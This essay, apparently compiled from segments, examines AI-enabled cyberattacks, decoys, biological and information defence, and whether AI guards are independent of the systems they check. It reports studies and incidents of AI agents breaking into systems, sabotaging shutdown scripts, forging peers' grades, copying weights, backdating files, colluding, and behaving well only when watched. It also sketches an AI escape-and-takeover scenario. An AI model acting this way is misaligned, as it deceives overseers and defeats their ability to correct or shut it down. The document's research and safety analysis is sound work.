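Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that Hugging Face used AI to investigate an intrusion, but had to switch to Chinese open-weight models after safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered the work. An investigator has to examine malicious code and reconstruct what an intruder did, and a safeguard may be unable to distinguish such requests from an attacker's. A programme such as Daybreak Blue helps only if a company has arranged access before an attack, because the company may have only minutes or hours to respond and cannot use that time to apply.

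The incident is at best a partial success for defence. Hugging Face noticed the attack and recovered enough evidence to study it, but the agents had already reached an important database. If the agents had been trying to destroy data rather than learn about a test, they might have done great damage before anyone knew where they came from.

A victim can disconnect machines and replace stolen passwords, but it cannot switch off agents running on someone else's computers. In this case, OpenAI could switch them off once it knew they were its own. Nobody could switch off an open-weight model that a criminal runs on their own or stolen machines, so defenders would have to keep blocking it for as long as the attack continued.

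Identifying an AI attacker can take much longer than it did in July. According to Heaton's site, OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a library of code that programmers share, in May, and nobody worked out who was behind the attack until September. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that by the autumn OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached outside systems during tests. Martin notes that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so ordinary precautions might have stopped many of them.

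### Decoys

Defenders can also set decoys, such as a file that seems to contain passwords but that no employee has any reason to open. If an intruder opens the file or tries the passwords, the defender receives an alert. Decoys avoid some of the difficulties that Chismon describes. They change nothing that employees depend on, and their alerts are unusually likely to be real because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to touch a decoy.

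AI attackers may be especially easy to trap. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* describes research published in June by the security company Horizon3, which tested 21 AI models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers, and some fell for them more than 90 per cent of the time. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, suggests that models learn about hacking from public material, which teaches them to open the kinds of files used as decoys, and know little about what a particular company's network should look like.

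Antani claims that well-placed decoys, together with a process for responding to them, can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". His company sells defences against such attackers, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, which is stronger than its own figures support. If 100 AI attackers each broke into a different company and the decoys worked as well as in the tests, about 21 would avoid them. When an attack costs a few hundred dollars, a criminal could afford to lose the other 79.

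More decoys would help, though perhaps not by much, because a model that recognises one fake password file will probably recognise another like it. If the chances were independent, a model with a 21.5 per cent chance of avoiding each of two decoys would avoid both only about 5 per cent of the time. Antani accepts that a capable attacker may see through the deception, and he also advises companies to install patches and limit access.

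Attackers can also adapt by telling a model to expect traps or training one on examples of them. The models in the June study were older than GPT-6 Astra, and other weaknesses in AI attackers have not lasted long. In August, for example, the security company Ensign InfoSecurity reported that all ten models it tested had broken into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal passwords and move between machines reliably. By December, two models were getting through Zero Energy in every completed run. An independent test of the newest models, in which only some knew there might be decoys, would give a much better idea of how long this advantage will last.

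A decoy also doesn't stop an attacker by itself. If an AI opens a fake password file at two in the morning and the only person who can disconnect the machine reads the alert at nine, the attacker has seven more hours. A rule that disconnects any machine that accesses a decoy would act immediately. Since false alarms should be rare, this is one of the safer actions for a company to automate.

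## Does AI defence work outside computer security?

A software company can write a patch once and copy it to a billion computers at almost no cost. Few other protections can be copied this way. Somebody has to make and deliver every vaccine dose and every air filter, and persuade people to accept it. AI could speed up the design of these protections without removing most of the delay. If scientists needed two months to design a vaccine and factories could then make 500 million doses a month, it would take 18 months for eight billion people to get a dose each. If AI cut the design time to a day, it would still take about 16 months.

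In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) argues that defensive AI should be extended to biology and disinformation. Banks already use models that learn what normal transactions look like and flag suspicious ones within milliseconds, and email providers catch fraudulent messages in a similar way. Nouri wants models to check orders for synthetic DNA and spot coordinated fake accounts. However, his examples already in use are all digital and come from fields where the defender sees every transaction and can block one instantly.

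### Biology

Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the most detailed optimistic case in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

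Buterin would combine several protections against airborne disease. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he puts the likely range at 10 to 20.

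A disease's R0 is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if that number falls below one. Estimates for measles are usually 12 to 18, so cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would just about stop it, as Buterin claims, but a factor of 10 would not.

The result also depends heavily on how many people and buildings have the protections. If each measure reaches only half of them, cleaner air cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, quick testing by 1.5 instead of three, and stronger immunity by 1.2 instead of 1.5. Together they cut it by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18. That would stop a disease with an R0 of 2.5, but with an R0 of 15 each case would still infect about five people.

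Detection should benefit from AI sooner, because a few sensors in a city's sewers can cover a large population. If cases double every week, noticing an outbreak five weeks sooner means it is 32 times smaller when health officials start to respond. The usual laboratory test, PCR, finds only genetic sequences that scientists already know, so Buterin wants sensors that can read unfamiliar ones.

Buterin (2025) imagines in *d/acc* how this might work in 2042. A day after scientists sequence a new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. Most people do nothing at first, because filters in buildings already slow the disease, and the outbreak ends after about 60 per cent of people follow their testers' prompts to wear masks or stay home. In this story, the updates and instructions spread like software, but the filters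 must be installed before the outbreak.

Installing air-cleaning systems depends mainly on money and persuasion. A building's owner pays for cleaner air, but other people get most of the benefit. Buterin also recalls that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne, and that vaccine mandates caused a political backlash. A vaccine that spreads from person to person, a more radical option, would be much easier to distribute, but people could not refuse it. Otto and SammyDMartin list such a vaccine's legality and public acceptance among the main uncertainties in biological defence.

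They rate biology as strongly favouring attackers at present and computer security as only moderately favouring them, though they call these ratings speculative. Nouri reports that in 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses, despite the company's efforts to prevent this. The Course Correct, a blog about catastrophic risks, cites OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme as an example of how popular the defensive approach has become. None of this is comparable to Mosk's study of software flaws, which counted what changed after firms received a new model, and the case for AI in biological defence still rests mostly on its potential.

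### Persuasion

Hardly anyone disputes what spam is, but people often disagree about what counts as propaganda, which weakens LeCun's comparison between filtering the two. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, separates "cyber defence", where reasonable people can agree who the attacker is, from "info defence", where they often cannot. Everyone agrees that someone who empties a stranger's account is a thief. But a misleading post about immigration may look like an attack to one reader and an overdue truth to another, so an AI that blocks it takes a side.

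Buterin admires Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X) that lets users add corrections to posts, because it partly avoids this problem. It favours notes that people across the political spectrum find helpful over those with the most votes, so a note that 100 people on each side approve could rank above one that 1,000 people on one side like. The system needs no central judge, but it works badly when the two sides agree on nothing, and it corrects public posts rather than private conversations.

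For private conversations, Buterin wants people to have an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interests. An early example is the Taiwanese app Message Checker, which scans messages on a person's phone for suspicious links and rumours. He accepts that a hostile AI might be more intelligent than the assistant, but he hopes that a person helped by a slightly weaker AI could still resist it.

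An AI assistant could plausibly defend people against AI persuasion when it only has to check a fact. This is less plausible when the persuader says nothing false. An AI could befriend a lonely person over several months, mention only the true facts that suit its purpose and never send anything that a checker would flag. Otto and SammyDMartin leave open whether defensive AI could reliably counter this kind of manipulation, and whether a persuasive AI could overcome people's strong convictions at all.

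Elections add a difficulty, because a voter who uses an assistant is still governed by whoever other people elect. Suppose a candidate leads by 51 per cent to 49, and an AI campaign would persuade 2 per cent of the electorate to switch to the rival, who would then win 51 to 49. If assistants protected half of those voters, the result would be a tie, so they would have to protect more than half for the leader to win. The people most willing to install such a tool may also be the ones who least need it.

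Buterin concedes that universal adoption would be very hard to achieve quickly. If everything important happens within one election cycle, he thinks protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions might be enough. Many of them already consult several AIs. Otto and SammyDMartin also observe this but conclude that outsiders can add little, because decision makers are hard for safety researchers to reach and will adopt tools that clearly help them.

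The evidence on detecting AI-generated falsehoods is discouraging. Nouri wrote in August 2025 that detection tools were not keeping up, and that such falsehoods already filled product reviews, social media and search results. Buterin described the personal checkers that existed that summer as scattered pilots. Even a perfect detector of fake images would not be enough, because people cannot judge whether a persuasive argument is true just by knowing whether an AI wrote it.

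### Does a defender have to hold every domain?

Otto and SammyDMartin's "single domain theorem" holds that losing one decisive domain is enough to lose everything. They contrast it with the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's holes. Three independent layers that each stop 80 per cent of attacks together let through fewer than 1 per cent. But this works only if the same attack has to get past every layer, and an air filter, for example, does not stop hacking. If an attacker tries five separate domains and the defender has a 95 per cent chance of holding each, the defender holds all five only about 77 per cent of the time.

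The theorem's condition may be hard to meet. In Otto and SammyDMartin's example, an AI escapes from its training environment, talks someone into copying it onto a system connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again. To do this, it must get past computer security, human judgement and the weapon's physical protection. If each had a 50% chance of stopping the AI, the plan would work one time in eight.

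Buterin doubts that a single biological attack would wipe out humanity, because air filters, rapid testing and stronger immunity would limit the pathogen's spread. He thinks a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. That risk might not deter an AI with little to lose, such as one that expects its developer to delete it.

An attacker's strength in one domain can also weaken defences in another. Buterin says his biological defences work only if the hostile AI does not control all the local authorities in charge of physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and has not convinced people that they need no defences. An AI that was overwhelmingly good at hacking could switch off the sensors, and one that was overwhelmingly persuasive could stop anyone from buying them. The theorem therefore seems more convincing for hacking and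 persuasion than for biology. Buterin replies that hacking should get harder in the long run, because developers with good AI tools will find the flaws in critical software before they release it.

Causing a catastrophe requires much less than taking over. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible does not need to govern the survivors, so success in one domain could be enough.

### Can the law authorise defence in advance?

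A lawful defensive AI has to respect limits that a harmful one ignores. Otto and SammyDMartin also consider a harder case, in which an AI gains power by manipulation without breaking any law, so the police never have grounds to act. A defensive AI that broke the law to stop it might cause a public backlash, perhaps so great that the defender could continue only by taking over the world itself.

But legislatures can change what is lawful. Fire crews may enter a burning house without the owner's consent, and health authorities can quarantine travellers who have committed no crime. A law could similarly let a public agency disconnect any AI that copies itself onto other people's computers, whatever its purpose, and require a judge to review the decision the next day. Otto and SammyDMartin accept that more permissive rules are possible, but warn that they could threaten citizens and might not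 pass until the public understood the danger. National laws also don't apply abroad, and an agency that disabled a foreign data centre might start the conflict it was trying to prevent.

Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines before an attack. If he were convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a "soft pause", meant to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that stopped it unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval each week. Every machine would depend on the same signatures, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company.

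Such a law would authorise drastic action long before anyone needed it, without requiring proof that a particular AI had committed a crime. It would also shut down most of the AI used for defence, so governments would need protections that work without it.

Many protections require no special permission, such as filtering the air in your own home or scanning your own messages. Legal limits matter most when defenders have to act against somebody else's system. Buterin thinks defence should mostly protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") rather than hunt down attackers, partly because a powerful AI could seize a central system for hunting threats and turn it against the public.

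### Defensive acceleration

This preference is part of defensive acceleration (d/acc), a broader policy that Buterin proposed in 2023. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential (speeding up some technologies more than others). Developers would build things that make defence easier without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin applies the idea to physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. D/acc differs from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological progress in general.

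Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation support each other. People can manage without a strong protector when defending is easy, but they look for one when attacking is easy, and that protector may then keep power permanently. His favourite example is Switzerland, which has mountains that make invasion difficult and leaves much power to its cantons. One country is weak evidence, and mountains have also sheltered dictatorships, but his reasoning does not depend on geography.

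He also explains why he would keep every part of the policy. Spreading AI widely without favouring defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. Centralised defence fails if the centre is the danger. Slowing all technology gives up large benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect powerful AI within a few years. They argued that there would be no time to build all these defences, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous technologies. He largely agreed, and proposed the liability rules and the soft pause in response. By July 2025 he was writing that slowing superintelligent AI was still good. Defensive acceleration therefore relies on regulation more than its name suggests.

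### Would better defences prevent attacks?

The Course Correct criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety depends mainly on inventing better defences. It argues that the offense-defense balance is always specific to a particular conflict, and that a defence that helps in one can do harm in another. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out an invader. A different neighbour has secretly stockpiled biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear, so they make a biological attack more likely.

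Missile defences raise a similar problem. A state that can stop its rival's missiles may feel freer to attack, and the rival may strike before the defences are ready. The Course Correct concludes that peace depends more on statecraft than on innovation, and that people worried about catastrophic risks neglect alliances and the institutions that investigate threats.

Deterrence also depends on what an attack costs. An attacker who cares only about the expected result will attack when *pG* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the value of success to them and *C* is the cost of trying. Suppose *G* is 100 and a new defence cuts *p* from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. An attack that costs 20 is no longer worthwhile, but one that costs 5 still is. With *p* at 10 per cent, ten independent attempts have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Cheap AI attackers make low-cost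 and repeated attempts more likely.

This is a good objection to relying on deterrence, as Buterin does when he argues that partial failure would discourage a powerful AI. The objection is weaker against protections that reduce harm even if they deter no one. Clean indoor air, for example, prevents ordinary flu, and a neighbouring state would be unlikely to treat a ventilation system as preparation for war. The Course Correct itself supports careful defensive work, especially against lone terrorists, where it is clear which side is the defender.

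### A weapon nobody can stop

Other critics think decentralised defence would fail even if most protections worked. They expect advanced AI to make some extremely destructive weapons cheap, and the AI to become cheaper as training methods improve. If even one of those weapons has no defence, giving everyone powerful AI for protection also gives some people the means to destroy everyone else.

The risk depends heavily on how many people or governments have access to such a weapon. Suppose each has a one in a million chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one uses it that year is about one in 100,000 if ten have access, and about 63 per cent if a million do. Better defences can lower these figures only if they work against that particular weapon.

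Buterin concedes that his biological defences do not cover insect-sized killer drones or mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones and which immune systems might fail to recognise. He replies that neither could deliver the sudden, complete victory described in *AI 2027*, and that it is easier to see how people with comparable technology might defend themselves. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of an AI that wants to rule, but not to the fear of an accident or of someone who wants only destruction.

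The critics usually propose letting a central authority get the most powerful AI first and remove dangerous abilities from the AI it lets others use. Buterin thinks this would take away the countermeasures people would need if that authority, or its AI, turned against them. His own proposals allow a compromise in which a society restricts a few weapons or pauses the largest computers while spreading filters, vaccines and secure software as widely as possible. Its success would depend on whether governments could identify early enough which technologies to restrict.

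Seth Herd, commenting on Otto and SammyDMartin's essay, thinks such defences would work against roughly human-level AI but not against AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expects them to provide months or years of extra safety, which he thinks could be crucial.

A reader of Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* raised a different problem. In that scenario the best AIs have formed a coalition, and they would also design the vaccines and sensors. If a protection threatened their plans, they could choose not to invent it or supply a version that did not work.

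## Would the defending AIs be safe and independent of the AIs they guard against?

An AI that designs vaccines or guards a network protects people only if it acts in their interest and can recognise what the attacker is doing. LeCun's answer to a rogue AI assumes that enough of the other powerful systems meet both conditions. That depends partly on how many systems there are, and even more on whether they fail independently.

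In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, where each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of ten independent systems is aligned is about 65 per cent. If any flaw in one would be shared by all ten, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

One aligned system may not be enough, however. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" without saying how large it would have to be, and the answer changes which world is safer:

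| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | Chance if outcomes are independent | Chance if all share one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 10% |
| At least 6 | about 0.015% | 10% |

If one aligned system is enough to protect people, it helps greatly for the systems to be independent. If three are needed, independence is a slight disadvantage. A majority of aligned systems is realistic only if the systems' alignment is correlated. Adding more independent systems doesn't help produce a majority, because if each has a 10% chance of being aligned, only about 100 of 1,000 would be.

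The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could still find a place in a coalition. This is plausible if the unaligned systems are divided and need allies, but less so if they all want people out of the way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that gambling once on a single AI could be safer than living among many that often fight. If wars between AIs had a 2 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, humanity's chance of survival would fall below 10 per cent after about 114 years.

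### Succeeding or failing together

A reader of their paper doubted that exactly one of ten AGIs would ever be friendly. Developers will get mixed results only if alignment is close to the limit of what their methods can do. If it is much harder or easier than that, nearly all attempts will fail or nearly all will succeed.

On this view, "10 per cent" mostly reflects uncertainty about which situation we are in. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, each system has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and if not, each has a 1 per cent chance. Any one system has about a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten is aligned is about 19 per cent instead of 65 per cent.

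Shutdown experiments give some idea of how far today's models share such flaws. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, researchers gave models problems to solve and a script that would switch them off before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of its first 100 runs. When the researchers then explicitly told each model to allow itself to be shut down, the only models that still sabotaged the script were three OpenAI reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

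*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes a larger experiment, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 all sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The models' behavior differed substantially, and the wording of the instructions affected it. The flaw is not universal, but it appears in models from several companies, so guarding one company's AI with another's would not necessarily avoid it.

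A reader of *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* suggested that a common training method leads models to resist shutdown. Developers reward reasoning models for answers that a program can check, and the models may go on behaving as if a hidden grader will score them at the end. If so, developers who rely heavily on this method could each produce the same flaw independently. This is only a guess, and the method cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning models differ so much in how often they resist.

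### Judges that make the same mistakes

A defending AI can be well aligned and still miss an attack because it makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in language models that grade or train other models.

They first needed a fair measure of similarity. Accurate models agree with each other often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent by chance. An earlier measure called error consistency corrects for this:

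k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models' results actually match on 91 per cent of questions, *k* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, meaning they have half the agreement possible beyond chance.

Error consistency treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula but corrects this weakness by counting only agreement on the same answer. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Suppose one model gives option A 80 per cent and option B 20 per cent, and another gives them 60 and 40. If each picked at random according to its own probabilities, they would choose the same option with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56. CAPA averages this figure over all questions to get the observed agreement.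 It calculates chance agreement by assuming that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a higher score means they share more mistakes.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions in 14 subjects. Each of the 39 answered every question twice, once from a list of options and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

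Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more like itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent.

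Accuracy explains part of that correlation, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve better marks. After allowing for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, generally weaker for the larger judges. A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so if it shares a false belief with the model it is grading, it marks the resulting mistake as correct. A guard that checks programs for hidden malicious code could fail the same way if it had the same wrong idea of what harmless code looks like.

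Differences between models also helped when one model trained another. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the larger model learned from the smaller one's answers and improved most where the two had made different mistakes. This could matter to developers who hope to use today's AI to make its successors safer.

Unfortunately, more capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this pattern among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Building a model on a different kind of network may not be enough to avoid these shared mistakes.

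The study shows that similarity and lenient marking are correlated, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it worse. It measured similarity only with multiple-choice questions, and the judges were models from 2024. Sharing a mistake in physics is also very different from sharing a hidden goal, so a high CAPA score would not mean that two models were likely to work together against their users.

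### Would AI systems collude?

AI systems collude when they work together against the people who deployed them to check one another. Drexler thought in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers could readily prevent this. Collusion works only if the systems have compatible goals, recognise one another as allies and keep the plan secret, which any one of them could expose. This would be difficult for systems that differ in design, knowledge and role, especially if they could not communicate freely or remember earlier dealings.

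Suppose a plot needs five AI systems, and each has an 80 per cent chance of joining. If they decide independently, all five will join about 33 per cent of the time. If the plot needs twenty, all of them will join only about 1 per cent of the time. But five copies of one model, given the same information, would probably all decide the same way, so the chance of all five joining would be close to 80 per cent. A model's copies are therefore the worst choice for guarding against it, because they share its blind spots and have less reason to distrust it.

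The usual reply is that highly capable systems could find a common interest even if they were very different. An AI with the goal of building factories and one with the goal of collecting data might conflict on almost everything, but both would achieve more if people could not switch them off. They could cooperate and divide the gains. Distrust would matter less if they could read each other's code or make agreements that neither could break. Systems with similar training might also predict each other's actions without communicating.

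A common interest gives AI systems a motive to collude, but they still have to find out who shares it, and a loyal guard could report any plot proposed to it. In the thought experiment, at least one of ten independent AGIs would probably be aligned. One informer can be enough to ruin a conspiracy, even if it would be far too weak to defeat the other systems in a fight. Independence is therefore more useful for exposing a plot than for defeating one already under way. It also helps only while people can understand the warning and act on it, and Drexler's critics doubt that they could if the systems were far more intelligent than their operators.

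### Tests of models protecting one another

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can cooperate in ways nobody authorised, but those agents all came from OpenAI and none was assigned to guard the others. Experiments in which one model decides whether another survives provide more direct evidence. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the first of these experiments, by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports results for eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies.

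Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain and had records of how well it had got on with a second agent, its "peer". *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, describes the set-up in detail. In one version, a memory file summarises 47 rounds of games with the peer and gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The model then gets a routine job that will end in the peer's shutdown if the model follows the rules.

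In one task, the model had to mark 20 of its peer's answers, and company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold such as 80 per cent. In another, it had to move files from a server that was about to close, leaving behind anything last changed before 2025. Those older files included the peer's weights (its trained parameters). Nobody asked the model to protect its peer or offered it a reward for doing so.

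All eight models protected their peers in some way. They gave failing peers passing marks, switched off the shutdown setting or copied a peer's weights to another server. Some followed the rules when told that people were watching and broke them when told that nobody was. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro changed the date on the weights file so that the file would qualify to be moved.

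Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the job openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An operator can respond to a refusal by giving the job to someone else, but may not notice a forged score, so a guard that refuses openly is much less dangerous than one that forges scores.

Ordinary leniency does not fully explain the false marks, because the researchers also measured how often each model gave the same work an undeserved pass when the policy did not mention shutdown, and subtracted that rate. The copied weights have a more innocent explanation, since a careful employee might also save a valuable file before wiping a disk, and the second server belonged to the same company. But the file was worth the same whatever the peer's trust score, so its value does not explain why models protected trusted peers more often.

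Having a peer also made models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of runs with a peer present and 1 per cent without one. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found a similar effect in a separate experiment on four models. Mentioning a peer raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Yang also found that some models overrode shutdown decisions, some refused on principle and some complied fully. If these differences hold up, an operator could at least choose a guard from the models that comply.

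Such results can depend on how researchers word the task. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when the prompt did not stress the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told him that her team's prompts had no such emphasis. Her group also reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs that developers use to run agents, with servers that the agents could log into. But in those tests, the user's message told the agent not to ask for clarification because the user had to leave, which removed the most natural way to raise a concern. In 16 cases the agents noticed that the supposed weights were almost entirely zeros, and may have guessed that they were in a test, but the researchers saw no major change in their behaviour.

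### What the replication found

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes an attempt by other researchers to repeat the main experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs of each combination of model, job and peer. In most cases, they confirmed that models protected their peers and did so more when the peer had been cooperative, but they could not confirm how strong the effect was. With 50 runs, a model whose true rate is 50 per cent could easily score between 36 and 64 per cent.

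Their results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results from those they had published when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have altered the model between the runs. Either way, the 99.7 per cent figure describes one model in one test at one time and is not a general rate.

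The replication also tested whether models were loyal to AIs in particular. The researchers replaced the peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low mark, and kept the history of cooperation the same. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected humans and AIs. This counts against the idea that models see themselves as a group with interests opposed to ours, though the samples were so small that the test could have missed a moderate difference. However, a model that lets off anyone it has worked well with is an unreliable guard even if it doesn't favour AIs.

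The models seem to protect their peers deliberately. In 99 per cent of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it wrote in its reasoning that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to protect its peer but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to. Among five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the larger models generally protected peers less, which is mildly encouraging if defenders expect to use the most capable models.

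### What would make a guard independent?

The obvious precaution is to use a guard from a different developer. By default, the peers in the Berkeley tests belonged to the same model family as the model judging them, so "Gemini Agent 1" judged "Gemini Agent 2". An operator can't infer from those rates how Gemini would treat a Claude model. The operator can test this, as the follow-up does, by telling the same model that its peer is a Gemini, Claude or Llama agent, or an invented one called Alpha, and comparing how often it breaks the rules in each case.

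How much it helps to use a guard from a different developer depends on why models protect their peers, and Song says her team does not know the reason. Models may be imitating their training text, which includes many stories about loyal friends and machines that resist being switched off. If so, models from two companies that trained on the same stories could behave the same way, and a guard would need different training data as well as a different developer. That is hard to arrange because the leading companies all want as much good text as they can get, although a developer could remove particular kinds of material.

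Another possibility is that safety training teaches models too broad an idea of harm, so that they treat shutting down an agent like hurting a person. In that case the developer's own choices matter more, and guards from different companies should differ more. The replication's test of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, suggests the problem may be hard to train away. The model's combined rate of misbehaviour barely changed across three successive stages of training, going from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1 per cent. By the end it copied weights less often, but it more often behaved well only when it believed people were watching. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have thought the training had worked. Larger models may respond differently.

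An operator could avoid giving a guard AI any history of cooperation with the system it checks, since models protected trusted peers most. This should reduce the problem but not remove it, because all the models gave some protection even to peers that had treated them badly.

A company that uses its own model to guard its own product has a commercial reason to accept a guard that rarely raises an alarm. An outside supplier might be stricter, unless it depends on that company for most of its income. A developer can also reward the guard during training for finding real faults and never for the success of the system it checks. This reduces the guard's incentive to collude only if its goals come to match what the developer rewards, and ensuring that match is itself the alignment problem.

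A more independent guard can also be less capable. Suppose developer A's guard misses 5 per cent of ordinary attacks, but 50 per cent of attacks by A's own model because the two share blind spots. Developer B's guard is weaker on ordinary attacks and misses 15 per cent of both kinds. Someone who could afford only one guard would do better with A's if they mainly faced ordinary attacks, and with B's if they mainly faced attacks by A's model. Using both would be better still. If the guards missed attacks independently, 7.5 per cent of those by A's model would get past both. The figure would be higher if B had trained its guard on text that A's model wrote, and B's customers might have no way of knowing that.

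## How concentrated is the development of foundation models?

An operator who wants a guard from a different developer needs several capable developers to choose from. The industry looks more concentrated at some points in the supply chain than at others. Dozens of companies now build foundation models, but most of them depend on the same few suppliers of chips and computing power, and only a handful can build models that match the strongest.

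### From chips to applications

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, describes AI as a stack made up of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists*.

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Most developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs). *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. A rival has to spend years designing a competitive chip, find one of the few factories able to make it, and persuade customers to rewrite software they built for Nvidia's chips. Google designs its own AI chips, which are not GPUs, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing is somewhat smaller.

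Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent them out. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, published in June 2026, the three largest companies had 74 per cent of the world market in 2023. Wheeler said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two thirds of American cloud computing capacity. Data centres cost billions of dollars, and customers have a reason to rent AI from the provider that already stores their data.

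The number of companies competing to develop models has grown sharply. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models in use rose from 22 to 453.

Applications are the easiest layer to enter, because a new company can rent a model instead of building one. But a company that owns a popular operating system or office program can make its own AI the default there, and many users never change a default.

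### Measuring concentration

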